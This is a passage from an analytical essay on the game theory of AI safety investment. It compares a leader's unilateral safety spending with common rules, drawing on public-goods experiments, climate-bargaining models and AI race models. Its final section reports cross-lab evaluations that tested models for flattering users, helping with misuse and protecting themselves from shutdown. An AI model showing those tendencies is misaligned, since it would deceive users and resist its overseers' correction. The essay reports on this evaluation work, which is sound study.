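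Followers only partly match the leader. Leaders gave 60% of their tokens and followers gave 48%. When a leader gave 10 percentage points more, followers gave about 7 more. *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023), a separate meta-analysis, reports a similar ratio, with followers giving about 79% of what the leader gave.

The effect lasted throughout the experiments, which ran for 10 to 20 rounds. Giving fell by about 1.2 percentage points a round in groups without a leader and 0.7 in groups with one. The difference between those rates depends heavily on a single study, but the higher level of giving under a leader doesn't.

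Leaders earn less than their followers, but about as much as they would in a group without a leader. If players in the four-person game gave the average amounts, a leader would end a round with about 30.4 tokens, a follower with 33.4, and a player in a leaderless group with 30.7. Eichenseer likewise found that leaders are usually no worse off than the average player in a leaderless group.

Giving more can even leave the leader better off. An extra token costs the leader 1 and returns 0.4 directly. If each of the three followers responds with 0.7 tokens, the leader gets back another 0.84, for 1.24 in total. The leader breaks even if each follower adds half a token. With only two followers, the 0.7-token response returns 0.96 in total, slightly less than the token cost. These calculations assume that followers are reacting to the leader, but part of the correlation may arise because leaders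 who expected generous followers gave more.

This kind of matching would change the earlier result for L and R. R stayed at level 1 when L went to 1.5, because R cared only about its own payoff. If R instead matched 70% of L's increase, it would go to level 1.35. L's payoff would then be 1.725, up from 1.5 before it invested, so L would gain by going first. R's payoff without an agreement would be about 1.94, and it would accept any standard from 1.65 to 2.35, where before it accepted only 2.

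It is uncertain whether companies behave like the players in these experiments. Many players are willing to give if others do, and they dislike taking advantage of someone generous. A company's board answers to shareholders, who may not share these motives. Players also see exactly how much the leader contributed and don't compete with the leader for customers. Because they don't negotiate a binding standard, the experiments are better evidence that rivals will invest more in safety than that they will agree to a stricter standard.

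In the experiments, leadership works less well when the role rotates, and better when players can punish or reward one another. Followers also copy a leader who contributes little. Gächter and Renner found that groups develop a path dependency which "the leader can hardly correct". A developer that starts with weak safeguards and improves them later may therefore have less influence than one that starts with strong ones.

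### The leader's interest in a common rule

A developer that has already invested in safety can gain from a common rule that brings its rival up to its level. In the earlier case where the laxer developer gains 0.2 for each unit of difference in safety, L gets 1.035 if it is at 1.5 and R is at 0.8. A common rule of 1.5 would raise L's payoff to 1.875 without requiring L to invest more. Of that 0.84 gain, 0.7 comes from R's added safety and 0.14 from the loss of R's competitive advantage. R would be worse off by 0.245.

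So investment can lead a developer to lobby for a higher standard. Anthropic's demands have grown. In 2025 it supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, because it thought the risks too unclear for anything stricter. By June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, binding security standards, and government power to block a model's release. The same month, Anthropic (2026) set out obligations for frontier developers in its *Advanced AI Framework*. In September Amodei also called for embedded evaluators.

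A less flattering explanation that fits the same facts is that a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if it raises its competitors' costs by more (Salop and Scheffman, 1983). Regulation often has that effect because part of the expense is the same whatever the firm's size. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion in August 2026. If compliance cost every developer $65 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue and 13% of the revenue of a company that brings in $500 million.

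David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, believes Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily meet, which would eliminate start-ups and freely available models, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* He also predicts long queues for testing and an advantage for China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* connects this suspicion to the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself while Anthropic is winning the race.

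Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or cover only the most capable models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set a revenue threshold of $500 million. Lawfare noted that start-ups dispute that these exemptions spare them the burden. Kahn argues more generally that large restaurant chains probably do find it easier to comply with food-safety rules, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules.

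The exemptions are a fairly good answer to the charge for small companies. They are a weaker answer for a mid-sized developer that has just crossed the threshold, or for one that releases its models openly and can't monitor how people use them. The charge is weakest for Google and OpenAI, which can afford to comply with almost anything Anthropic can, and their agreement matters most to a shared standard among leading developers. A government power to block releases would also fall heavily on Anthropic, whose models are among the most capable.

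Anthropic's support for regulation doesn't establish its motives, since a sincere leader and a cynical one would both gain from it. The details of a proposal are better evidence. A rule that required Anthropic's particular methods would deserve suspicion, but one that any competent developer could satisfy in its own way is hard to explain as an attempt to exclude rivals. If R wrongly believes that L wrote the standard to suit itself, R may overestimate its own costs and refuse terms that would have left it better off.

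## The case that one developer's investment weakens the bargain

Rivals may think a leader's proposed standard is fair and still refuse to sign it, because they already benefit from the leader's safety spending. Economists have developed this argument furthest for climate negotiations, where governments have long had to decide whether to cut emissions before others agree to. Schwerhoff and colleagues cite the emission permit markets that the European Union and California set up without waiting for the rest of the world.

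### What carries over from climate negotiation

A country pays for its own emissions cuts, but every country shares the benefit. The same is true of safety work to the extent that an accident at one laboratory harms the others. No government has authority over all countries, or over both American and Chinese AI developers. Governments left binding climate commitments to later talks, and each then had to choose its policies without knowing the eventual terms. The signatories of the White House accord are in much the same position until their January 2027 deadline for minimum internal standards.

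Companies differ from countries in ways that matter for bargaining. They compete for the same customers, so one may gain when another slows down. A developer can buy a rival and then bear the costs and get the benefits of safety at both companies. A single national law could bind all American developers. Countries can compensate one another with money or emission permits, but a company that paid a competitor to accept limits might break antitrust law. The company could perhaps offer tools or help with security instead.

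Climate economists study how one country's cut in fuel use lowers the price and leads other countries to burn more. A developer that pauses training might similarly free up chips for its rivals. Monitoring has the opposite effect because it uses extra chips, so the comparison depends on which safety investment the developer makes.

### When rivals do less because the leader does more

Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, studied a country that cuts emissions by more than its economic interest requires. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, describes this country as getting some non-economic benefit from its own cuts, while the other countries weigh only their costs against the benefit of lower total emissions. As the total falls, further cuts become less valuable to the other countries, so they cut less, which offsets only part of the first country's extra cut. But if the countries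 then negotiate, total emissions can end up higher than if the first country had not made its extra cut.

The earlier example with L and R left this reaction out because it treated every unit of safety as equally valuable. Suppose instead that each developer's payoff is:

3S − S²/2 − (own level)²/2

where S is the total safety of both. The next small step is now worth 3 − S per unit to each developer and costs its own level. When both are at 1, that step is worth 1 and costs 1, so neither wants to move. Each gets 3.5.

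If L raises its safety to 1.5, R's last bit of safety is worth only 0.5 to R but still costs 1. R therefore cuts back to 0.75, where value and cost are equal again. L added 0.5, but total safety rises by only 0.25, from 2 to 2.25. L's payoff falls to about 3.09 and R's rises to 3.94.

Under a common standard s, each developer gets 6s − 2.5s², which peaks at 3.6 when s = 1.2. Before anyone invests, both accept standards from 1 to 1.4. R refuses every common standard once L goes above about 1.1, whereas in the earlier example L could reach 1.5 before that happened. A standard of 1.2 would have brought total safety to 2.4, so if L's move to 1.5 prevents that agreement, it lowers total safety to 2.25. If the talks would have failed anyway, the move raises total safety from 2 to 2.25.

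Hoel concluded that an environmental group might be unwise to press its own government for unilateral emissions cuts. By analogy, employees who want AI to be safer might do better to press their company for a safety commitment that depends on what rivals do than for more safety spending regardless.

That inference depends on whether one developer's safety makes another's less valuable. It could if L's monitoring prevents so many accidents that lawmakers and customers stop worrying about R. But the opposite can happen when a single accident anywhere would be a disaster for everyone. Suppose L has a 50% chance of causing one and R can cut its own chance from 20% to 10%. R's work then raises the chance of avoiding disaster by 5 percentage points, from 40% to 45%. If L's chance were only 10%, the same work would raise it by 9 points, from 72% to 81%. R's safety becomes more valuable as L becomes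 safer because L is less likely to cause a disaster that R's work can't prevent.

This effect nearly disappears when risks are small. Cutting L's chance of an accident from 2% to 1% raises the value of R's work only from 9.8 to 9.9 points. Hoel's result is therefore a weak reason to expect rivals to cut their safety spending when accidents are unlikely and the main concern is one very large accident. It applies better to frequent, smaller harms that add up.

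### Why a developer might hold back before talks

Even if R never reacts to L's spending, L may have a reason to spend less before a negotiation. To show why, Beccherle and Tirole use the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for how two sides split the gain from a deal. Each side gets:

own no-agreement payoff + share × (joint payoff with a deal − both no-agreement payoffs)

The two shares add up to 1 and measure bargaining power. Each side also keeps any gains or losses from its early decisions, but these are already settled by the time of the talks.

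Under the formula, each side can improve its result by raising its own no-agreement payoff or lowering the other side's. A side with a share of one half gains 0.5 units for each unit by which it lowers the other's no-agreement payoff.

In the example with diminishing returns, the two developers' joint payoff is highest, at 7.2, when each invests 1.2. Suppose they have equal bargaining power and can pay each other, and that signing releases L from any commitment it made before the talks. The table shows how that commitment affects what L gets from the talks.

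| L's level if talks fail | R's level if talks fail | L's payoff if talks fail | R's payoff if talks fail | Joint gain from a deal | L's payoff with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 3.38 | 2.25 | 1.58 | 4.16 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.60 | 3.06 | 0.54 | 3.87 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 0.20 | 3.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 3.09 | 3.94 | 0.17 | 3.18 |

L does worst by investing first. After raising its safety to 1.5, it would have to pay R 0.42 to get R to sign a standard of 1.2, because R does so well without one. If L instead commits to no safety, it gets 4.16 from a deal. If the talks then failed, L would get 3.38, less than the 3.5 it started with, but R would lose far more and would pay to avoid that. Beccherle and Tirole call this the brinkmanship effect, which is strongest for a side with a lot of bargaining power.

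L would gain from lowering its safety level to 0.6 even if no talks followed. R would raise its level to 1.2 to make up part of the loss, and L would get 3.6 while spending less. This is called the rival's-cost effect. L's low level makes further harm worse for R, which pushes R to do more. The effect disappears if each unit of safety is worth the same whatever the total.

The other effect, which Beccherle and Tirole call effort substitution, concerns investments that make later safety work cheaper. The more safety a developer later provides, the more money such an investment saves. A good agreement would require a lot of safety. But what a developer gets from the agreement depends partly on what it would get without one, when it would provide less safety and save less from the investment. It therefore invests too little. The effect is strongest for a developer with little bargaining power.

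Beccherle and Tirole trace the underlying problem to Buchholz and Konrad (1994), who studied how countries might choose worse technology if they expect to bargain later. The example shows how little a developer may gain from better technology. Suppose L could build a monitoring tool that cuts its own safety costs by a tenth and that R can't use. After a deal, the tool would make the two developers better off by 0.077 in total, but L would get only 0.012 of that, while R would get 0.064 without paying for the tool. L would get so little because its lower costs would lead it to provide more safety if the talks failed, which makes R less eager for a deal.

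If L expected no negotiation, it would gain 0.018 from the tool. So if the tool cost 0.015 to build, L would build it if it expected no negotiation, but not if it expected one. An agreement signed beforehand could solve this problem by promising L a larger share of the saving.

Earlier, L's work also lowered R's costs, which helped L in the talks. A developer that keeps its tool to itself doesn't get that help either.

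Beccherle and Tirole proved that pollution is higher after delayed talks than it would be if the parties had signed a binding agreement at the start. The comparison between delayed talks and no talks at all is less clear. In some symmetrical cases, the incentives to hold back cancel out and early investment is the same either way. In others, the brinkmanship is so strong that pollution is higher than if the parties had never negotiated.

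A country can make its threat to pollute believable by building coal plants, which are expensive to close later, or by selling permits for future emissions. Once companies own those permits, the government has less reason to hold emissions down. Beccherle and Tirole advise countries that can't yet agree on a treaty to at least limit such sales.

An AI developer could do something similar by promising customers a new model by a fixed date, or by building a training system that makes monitoring expensive to add. It could then truthfully tell its rivals that a strict standard would cost it a great deal. The corresponding advice, again by inference, is that developers who can't yet agree on a monitoring standard should at least agree not to sign contracts or build systems that would make one harder to adopt.

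Size probably affects which tactic a developer uses. Small regions are likely to have little bargaining power, so Beccherle and Tirole expect their brinkmanship to fade while they keep their full incentive to underinvest. Among AI developers, the largest companies would then engage in open brinkmanship, while smaller ones would quietly underinvest.

All of this assumes that a developer expects the talks and cares more about their outcome than about its immediate risks. Anthropic and OpenAI invested more in safety after the breaches of July 2026, though they may not have expected to be negotiating an accord by September. Their response is some evidence that fear of another accident can outweigh bargaining tactics, at least for a few months after the last one.

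The bargaining formula also assumes that the two sides can pay each other. If L and R can't, but can agree on unequal levels, the same formula predicts that after L's early move to 1.5, L would provide about 1.56 and R about 0.88, which is less than R provided before anyone invested. Total safety would be about 2.44, slightly more than the 2.4 they would reach if neither had moved first. In this case, L's early move makes the bargain much worse for L but doesn't reduce total safety, so Hoel's warning about total harm doesn't hold for every set of payoffs.

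### A smaller gain from signing and a greater chance of failure

The Nash formula assumes that two sides always reach a deal if both could gain from one. Real negotiators may fail to because each is unsure what the other would accept. Konrad and Thum (2014), in *Climate Policy Negotiations with Incomplete Information*, found that when countries don't know one another's costs of cutting emissions, a unilateral commitment reduces the gains from cooperation and so makes an efficient agreement less likely.

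The gains shrink because the leader has already done part of what the agreement was meant to achieve. In the table, L's move from 1 to 1.5 cuts the joint gain from 0.20 to 0.17.

A smaller joint gain can cause more negotiations to fail. Suppose signing would impose a hidden cost on R, such as rebuilding its training software. L knows only that this cost is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 0.2. L makes one offer, and R accepts if the offer exceeds the cost. A larger offer is more likely to be accepted but leaves less for L, and L does best by offering R half of the joint gain. With a gain of 0.20, L offers 0.10 and R accepts half the time. With a gain of 0.17, L offers about 0.084 and R accepts 42% of the time.

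Some of these failures prevent deals that would benefit both sides. For example, when the joint gain is 0.20 and R's hidden cost is 0.15, L offers too little because it hopes R's cost is lower.

Applied to AI, the result suggests that a developer should be careful about how much it does alone just before negotiating standards whose burden is uncertain. A rival's claim that monitoring would disrupt its research may be true or may be a bargaining tactic. If the developer's own monitoring has already removed much of the shared danger, both sides have less to lose by holding out for better terms.

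Yet expected total safety can rise even when agreement becomes less likely. In this calculation, if L waits, the chance of agreement is 50%, and total safety is 2.4 with an agreement and 2 without one, so the expected total is 2.2. If L invests first, the chance of agreement is only 42%, but total safety without an agreement is 2.25, so the expected total is about 2.31. At these levels, L should wait only if waiting would raise the chance of agreement from 42% to at least 78%.

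### Replies from private information

In *Climate Policies with Private Information*, Helm and Wirl (2016) reached the opposite conclusion from Hoel. In their model, countries have private information about how much they would pay to protect the climate, and one country, the principal, offers the others a contract. If the principal commits to cutting emissions before the negotiation, total emissions always fall. They also found that it is often in the principal's interest to cut further than the usual contract would require.

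They attribute these results largely to two features of climate policy: each country's emissions affect many others, and what a country gets without a contract depends on how much it cares, which only that country knows. A principal without this information can't offer each country exactly enough to sign. It has to design its offers around what countries might be hiding, and its own early emissions cuts change how much they can gain by hiding it.

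Helm and Wirl's findings may be compatible with Konrad and Thum's. Both studied private information, but Konrad and Thum asked how likely an efficient agreement is, while Helm and Wirl asked what happens to total emissions. In the calculation with R's hidden cost, there were fewer agreements but more safety. A developer that wants signatures and one that wants fewer accidents could reasonably make different choices from the same evidence.

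Helm and Wirl's result differs from Hoel's, and which one applies depends on what the parties know and how they negotiate. AI developers can estimate one another's computing costs fairly well but know less about how much a rival's board would sacrifice to prevent an accident. This uncertainty favours Helm and Wirl's result. Their result is harder to apply when several companies of similar strength negotiate and none can set the terms. It fits better if one developer has something the others need, such as a monitoring system it can license on conditions.

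Early action can also reveal private information, as in the signalling models discussed earlier. Jakob and Lessmann (2011) showed in *Signaling in International Environmental Agreements* that a region can credibly reveal that it expects large benefits by acting early, and that this can make cooperation possible if the regions can pay each other. Brandt found a similar result for costs: if costs are similar across countries and one privately learns that cutting emissions is cheap, it can convince the others of this by making a large cut.

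But Brandt also found that the country that goes first is likely to be too optimistic about how the others will respond. It tends to be the country with the highest estimate of their response, and the highest of several uncertain estimates is likely to be too high. The same thing happens in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. This could apply to Anthropic, whose strategy is based on the belief that rivals will follow. Its willingness to go first is partly a sign that it expects more of them than other developers do.

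### The European Union's early pledge

Before the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, the European Union promised to cut emissions by 20% from their 1990 level whatever others did, and by 30% if the conference produced a satisfactory agreement. Beccherle and Tirole report that some observers thought European politicians had weakened their position by making concessions too early and showing how much they wanted a deal. Others thought the pledge showed good intentions and might get serious talks started.

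*The impact of the unilateral EU commitment* used a computer model of the climate and the economy to examine this strategy. It gives some support to going first, because it found negligible carbon leakage (the rise in emissions elsewhere when one region cuts its own). Schwerhoff and colleagues cite a separate study, by Bosetti and De Cian (2013), in which leakage rose slightly at first, but the spread of cleaner technology then outweighed both free-riding and the effect of cheaper fuel.

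In the simulation, Europe's conditional offer to raise its cut from 20% to 30% didn't give the United States enough reason to make a similar cut. But a suitable initial division of emission permits could hold together a larger and more ambitious group of countries than the Kyoto Protocol had in its first period. Permits are valuable, so giving reluctant countries more of them is a way to pay them to join.

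These results come from models and depend on assumptions about costs, trade and technology. The models also concern fuel and factories, so the finding of negligible leakage is weak evidence about whether AI customers would move to a laxer developer. The finding about permits probably applies better to AI, because it concerns what a reluctant party gains by signing. If so, a leader that promises to raise its own monitoring slightly may not persuade a rival that expects large costs. Offering that rival cheaper monitoring tools, or more time to comply, could do more to persuade it.

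## The case that only a rule binding every developer changes much

Supporters and critics of investing first both expect rivals to respond to what one developer does, but some economists think the response is too weak to matter much. They argue that a developer stands to gain so much by leading the market that it will keep racing whatever one rival does, and that only a rule binding every developer would slow the race by much.

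The idea goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which presents a simple model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance that it avoids a disaster. Suppose skill ranges from 0 to 1, no team knows anyone's skill (including its own), and each regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Two teams would then each choose a safety level of 0.5, while five would each choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If two teams know each other's skill, the chance of disaster is 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

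### What each developer weighs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimated how much more a common rule could achieve than one developer's restraint. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, and keeps to that share throughout. It puts a fixed 5% into safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes later models less dangerous, so a slower developer knows more when it reaches each stage, but it also spends longer there, which adds some risk.

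A catastrophe at any developer wipes out all of them. When a developer speeds up, it raises that risk for everyone but counts only its own loss. If there is no catastrophe, every developer keeps the ordinary value of its business, and one also wins a commercial prize. A developer that arrives before its rivals is more likely to win the prize. With Gan's figures, a developer one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals would win 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

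When all the developers race at the same pace, each stops speeding up where:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

V, the value of a month, is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. The hazard is the risk of catastrophe per month, and the cumulative hazard is its sum over the whole period. N is the number of developers. r, the monthly discount rate, measures how much a developer loses by waiting a month for its rewards. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning the prize. π is the prize as a share of everything at stake, which is the prize plus the ordinary value of all N businesses.

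To see where the condition comes from, suppose one developer speeds up enough to arrive a month sooner. It gains r by waiting less and κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning the prize. Its research creates one Nth of the hazard, so speeding up adds V/N to the danger. It keeps speeding up until the total gain equals the added danger, and multiplying both sides by N gives the condition.

A common rule would set the same research share for every developer. They would then all arrive at the same time, so none could improve its odds at the others' expense, and as a group they would take the whole hazard into account. The best rule for them would slow research until V = r.

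Gan assumes three developers, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a κ of 0.075 and a prize worth half the total. A racing developer then accepts a month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.083, and the prize accounts for 0.075 of that threshold. Under a common rule that binds all three developers, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough.

When developers race, they put 50% of their computing power into research, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they put 0.06% into research, finish in 69 months and have a 6% chance of catastrophe. This rule is so close to a halt that it is hard to imagine companies or governments agreeing to it. The best rule that delays arrival by at most a year leaves the chance of catastrophe at 47%.

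In the model, developers would also slow to the pace that a common rule would set if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. But real companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### When one developer slows down alone

If one of the three developers adopts the 0.06% share alone, its rivals cut their research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of the drop under the common rule. Gan finds similar proportions when the restraint is milder.

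| Research share adopted | Rivals' research share if one developer adopts it | Risk if one developer adopts it | Risk if all three adopt it | One developer's part of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the gain comes from the restrained developer's own slowdown. Total hazard in the model is the average across the three developers, so the effect of that slowdown can be calculated on its own. If the rivals didn't react, risk would fall to about 61%, so their response adds only about 4 points to the gain.

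At 0.06%, the developer that slows down would also arrive about four years after its rivals. By Gan's formula, its chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1%.

The 27% figure is low partly because the assumed danger is high. If three developers are each likely to cause a catastrophe, making one of them safe still leaves two that could. In terms of cumulative hazard, one developer's restraint achieves about 41% of the common rule's reduction, which is more than that developer's one-third share of the danger.

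Rivals could also speed up when one developer slows down. Each rival becomes more likely to win the prize and so has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason for caution. But as a rival's chance of winning approaches one half, a month's lead changes that chance by more, which is a reason to hurry. With N developers, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the ordinary value of one business, which is three times with three developers and eight times with four. Gan's main case lies exactly on this boundary, so rivals ignore a very slight slowdown and respond only to a larger one.

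### More safety work and a faster race

The White House accord covers safety practice and sets no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that it wouldn't slow the race. To estimate how much such a standard could still help, Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%. Risk falls only from 75% to 53.6%, partly because the developers race faster by increasing research from 50% to 75%, which uses all their remaining computing power. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, risk would be 4.1%.

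The developers speed up because safety work reduces the danger they could avoid by waiting, but most of the benefit remains. In another calculation, Gan assumes that safety research becomes 25% more productive. At an unchanged pace, that would lower the risk from 75% to 63%. The developers instead raise research to 61%, and risk falls to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain.

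Gan doesn't calculate what happens when one developer alone spends more on safety, although this is closer to what Anthropic and OpenAI have done. The model's figures allow a rough estimate. If one developer raised its safety share to 25% and its research share to 75% while its two rivals carried on as before, risk would fall to about 69%. That reduction is again a little over a quarter of what all three would achieve by doing the same. The estimate leaves out anything the rivals learn from that developer's safety work.

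### How much the inputs matter

The 18 months and the 75% are illustrative inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers put half of their computing power into research and chose κ to match. So the model shows how powerful an incentive the prize would have to be to make developers race that fast if they expected so much danger, but it can't establish that the prize is that powerful.

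Gan repeats the analysis with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A racing developer then accepts a month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.017. That is about 7 times the threshold under the common rule, compared with 33 times in the main case. The common rule lowers the risk from 25% to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 points in the main case.

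The reward for arriving early also explains less of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan removes this reward first, 69% of the gap closes, but only 20% closes if developers already count all the danger their own research adds. The average is 44%, compared with 65% in the main case. One developer's restraint is slightly more effective here. If it adopted the common rule's pace and its rivals didn't react, risk would fall from 25% to about 18.5%, which is 31% of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

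Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5% to 10%. When the risk at full speed is below about 12%, developers in the model would put at least half of their computing power into research even without a prize, because they dislike waiting and ignore one another's losses. At a 5% risk, even the common rule would slow them much less than in the main case.

The developers in the model also earn nothing from serving customers, so they lose no revenue by moving computing power into research. This assumption probably exaggerates how fast they would race. And each developer chooses one pace for the whole period, so none can respond if a rival speeds up. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't hold, but real developers might sustain mutual restraint without an enforcer if they could detect and respond to a breach quickly enough.

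### More competitors and larger dangers

Adding competitors speeds up Gan's race. When there are two developers, they put 11% of their computing power into research and the risk is 53%. With three developers, the figures rise to 50% and 75%, and with four they rise to 95% and 81%.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that a more fragmented industry is more dangerous. Their model divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms, whereas in Gan's each new developer brings its own computing power. Firms can spend their resources on speed or safety, and the more firms there are, the more of the pool goes to speed. Above a critical number, the firms race even though achieving AGI (AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of tasks) has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition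 may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

They are more hopeful than Gan about what one firm can do. If a company convincingly commits to investing more in safety and moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This is probably because, in their model, safety and speed draw on the same limited resources, so a firm that commits to safety also commits to moving more slowly. By that logic, monitoring should reassure rivals more than isolated test environments do, because it uses chips for as long as it runs.

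*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* disputes that greater danger is likely to slow everyone down. If a catastrophe would hurt a developer equally whoever caused it, and a rival is about to deploy anyway, then the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the developer's decision to deploy or wait. The paper also predicts that smaller disasters that serve as warnings wouldn't stop the race. The pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI after July 2026 are some evidence against that prediction, though they lasted only weeks. The paper proposes making a developer liable for the harm it causes and sharing the winner's prize.

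*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the model by Armstrong and colleagues to study prize-sharing. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to donate much of any extremely large profits from AI. In the model, a leading team that is 0.3 ahead in skill and regards losing as no better than a disaster chooses a safety level of 0.3. If every team promised half of the prize to causes it valued half as much as its own profits, the leader would choose 0.45.

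The clause is a conditional commitment that takes effect only if all competitors sign. Bova and colleagues found that firms are more often willing to sign when the race is more dangerous, and they cite an earlier result that the bargaining range widens as the shared danger grows. Greater danger may therefore make rivals accept a wider range of common rules, even if it doesn't slow a race by itself.

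### People and language models in a race game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race, using the choices of 338 online participants who played in pairs as competing companies. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, or the players split them if they tied.

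A winner's chance of losing all their earnings was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The experiment supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. People chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. Looking for other patterns, the researchers found that players tended to copy each other. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

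The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it wasn't significant when the analysis excluded first-round choices. A lead had no such effect on players who had just chosen Unsafe.

These patterns are correlations, and companies may not behave as the players did. An accident in the game hurt only the player who caused it, so the experiment doesn't test what people do when they share the danger. But copying can also help a safe developer. Players were more likely to switch to Safe when their opponent had just chosen it, which fits the earlier experiments on leading by example better than it fits a race in which rivals barely react.

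Language models differed from one another much more than the theory would suggest. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had several models play the same game and compared them with the human players. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. In races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect.

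It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but only 22% of questions about how a move changed the state of the race. Its choices also seemed to depend on which code letter stood for Safe. The differences between models are therefore weak evidence about their attitudes to safety, and even weaker evidence about the companies that make them.

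### Why acting alone can still be worthwhile

Someone who accepts all of Gan's figures can still favour acting alone, because cutting the risk from 75% to 57% is a large gain if the alternative is no rule. Even if one developer's restraint made a common rule impossible, waiting would lower the expected risk only if it gave that rule more than a 27% chance. If the best rule that governments would adopt delayed arrival by just a year, that chance would have to be above about 64%. A developer that also cares about its own profits has more reason to wait, since acting alone would mean giving up nearly all hope of the prize.

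Lawmakers writing a common rule also need a tested practice to copy. Only a developer that already runs real-time monitoring can tell a government what it costs, as OpenAI has done, or how often it stops legitimate work. Without that information, lawmakers might require something too weak to help or too expensive for anyone to carry out.

Governments could support a public project instead of relying on a private company to go first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such a project, if it put safety ahead of speed, could offer a safer path and encourage private competitors to be more cautious. But Anthropic and OpenAI already have working systems, and a new public project would take time to match them.

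One developer's safety research could also reduce risk before any rule exists. In Gan's calculation, making everyone's safety research 25% more productive lowers the risk from 75% to 66%, even after the developers speed up. That is half the improvement one developer achieves by nearly stopping its own research, and it would not require anyone to agree to slow down, provided that the developer's rivals could use what it had learned.

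## Whether rivals can use what the first developer built

People who disagree about investing first often have different investments in mind. As the worked example showed, an investment that only lowers a rival's risk, or that slows the developer making it, makes the rival harder to satisfy. If the investment also lowers the rival's costs, that can offset this effect. So the effect of Anthropic's or OpenAI's spending depends partly on whether a rival can use the results.

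### Secure evaluation

Tests are probably the easiest part of safety work to copy. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and two Claude models for tendencies such as flattering users, helping with misuse and protecting themselves from shutdown. In the part that took the most work, a Claude-based agent held thousands of simulated conversations with each company's models, and another copy of Claude scored them. OpenAI's o3 often matched or beat Anthropic's best public models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with harmful requests.

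Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's results had shown them limitations in Claude, and that testing OpenAI's models had improved their own tools. OpenAI (2025) said that exchanging tests in this way helps keep each laboratory's models facing new and challenging scenarios. It also reported that GPT-5 had improved substantially in areas such as avoiding flattery, but it launched that model within weeks of the tests, so the exchange can't explain much of the change.

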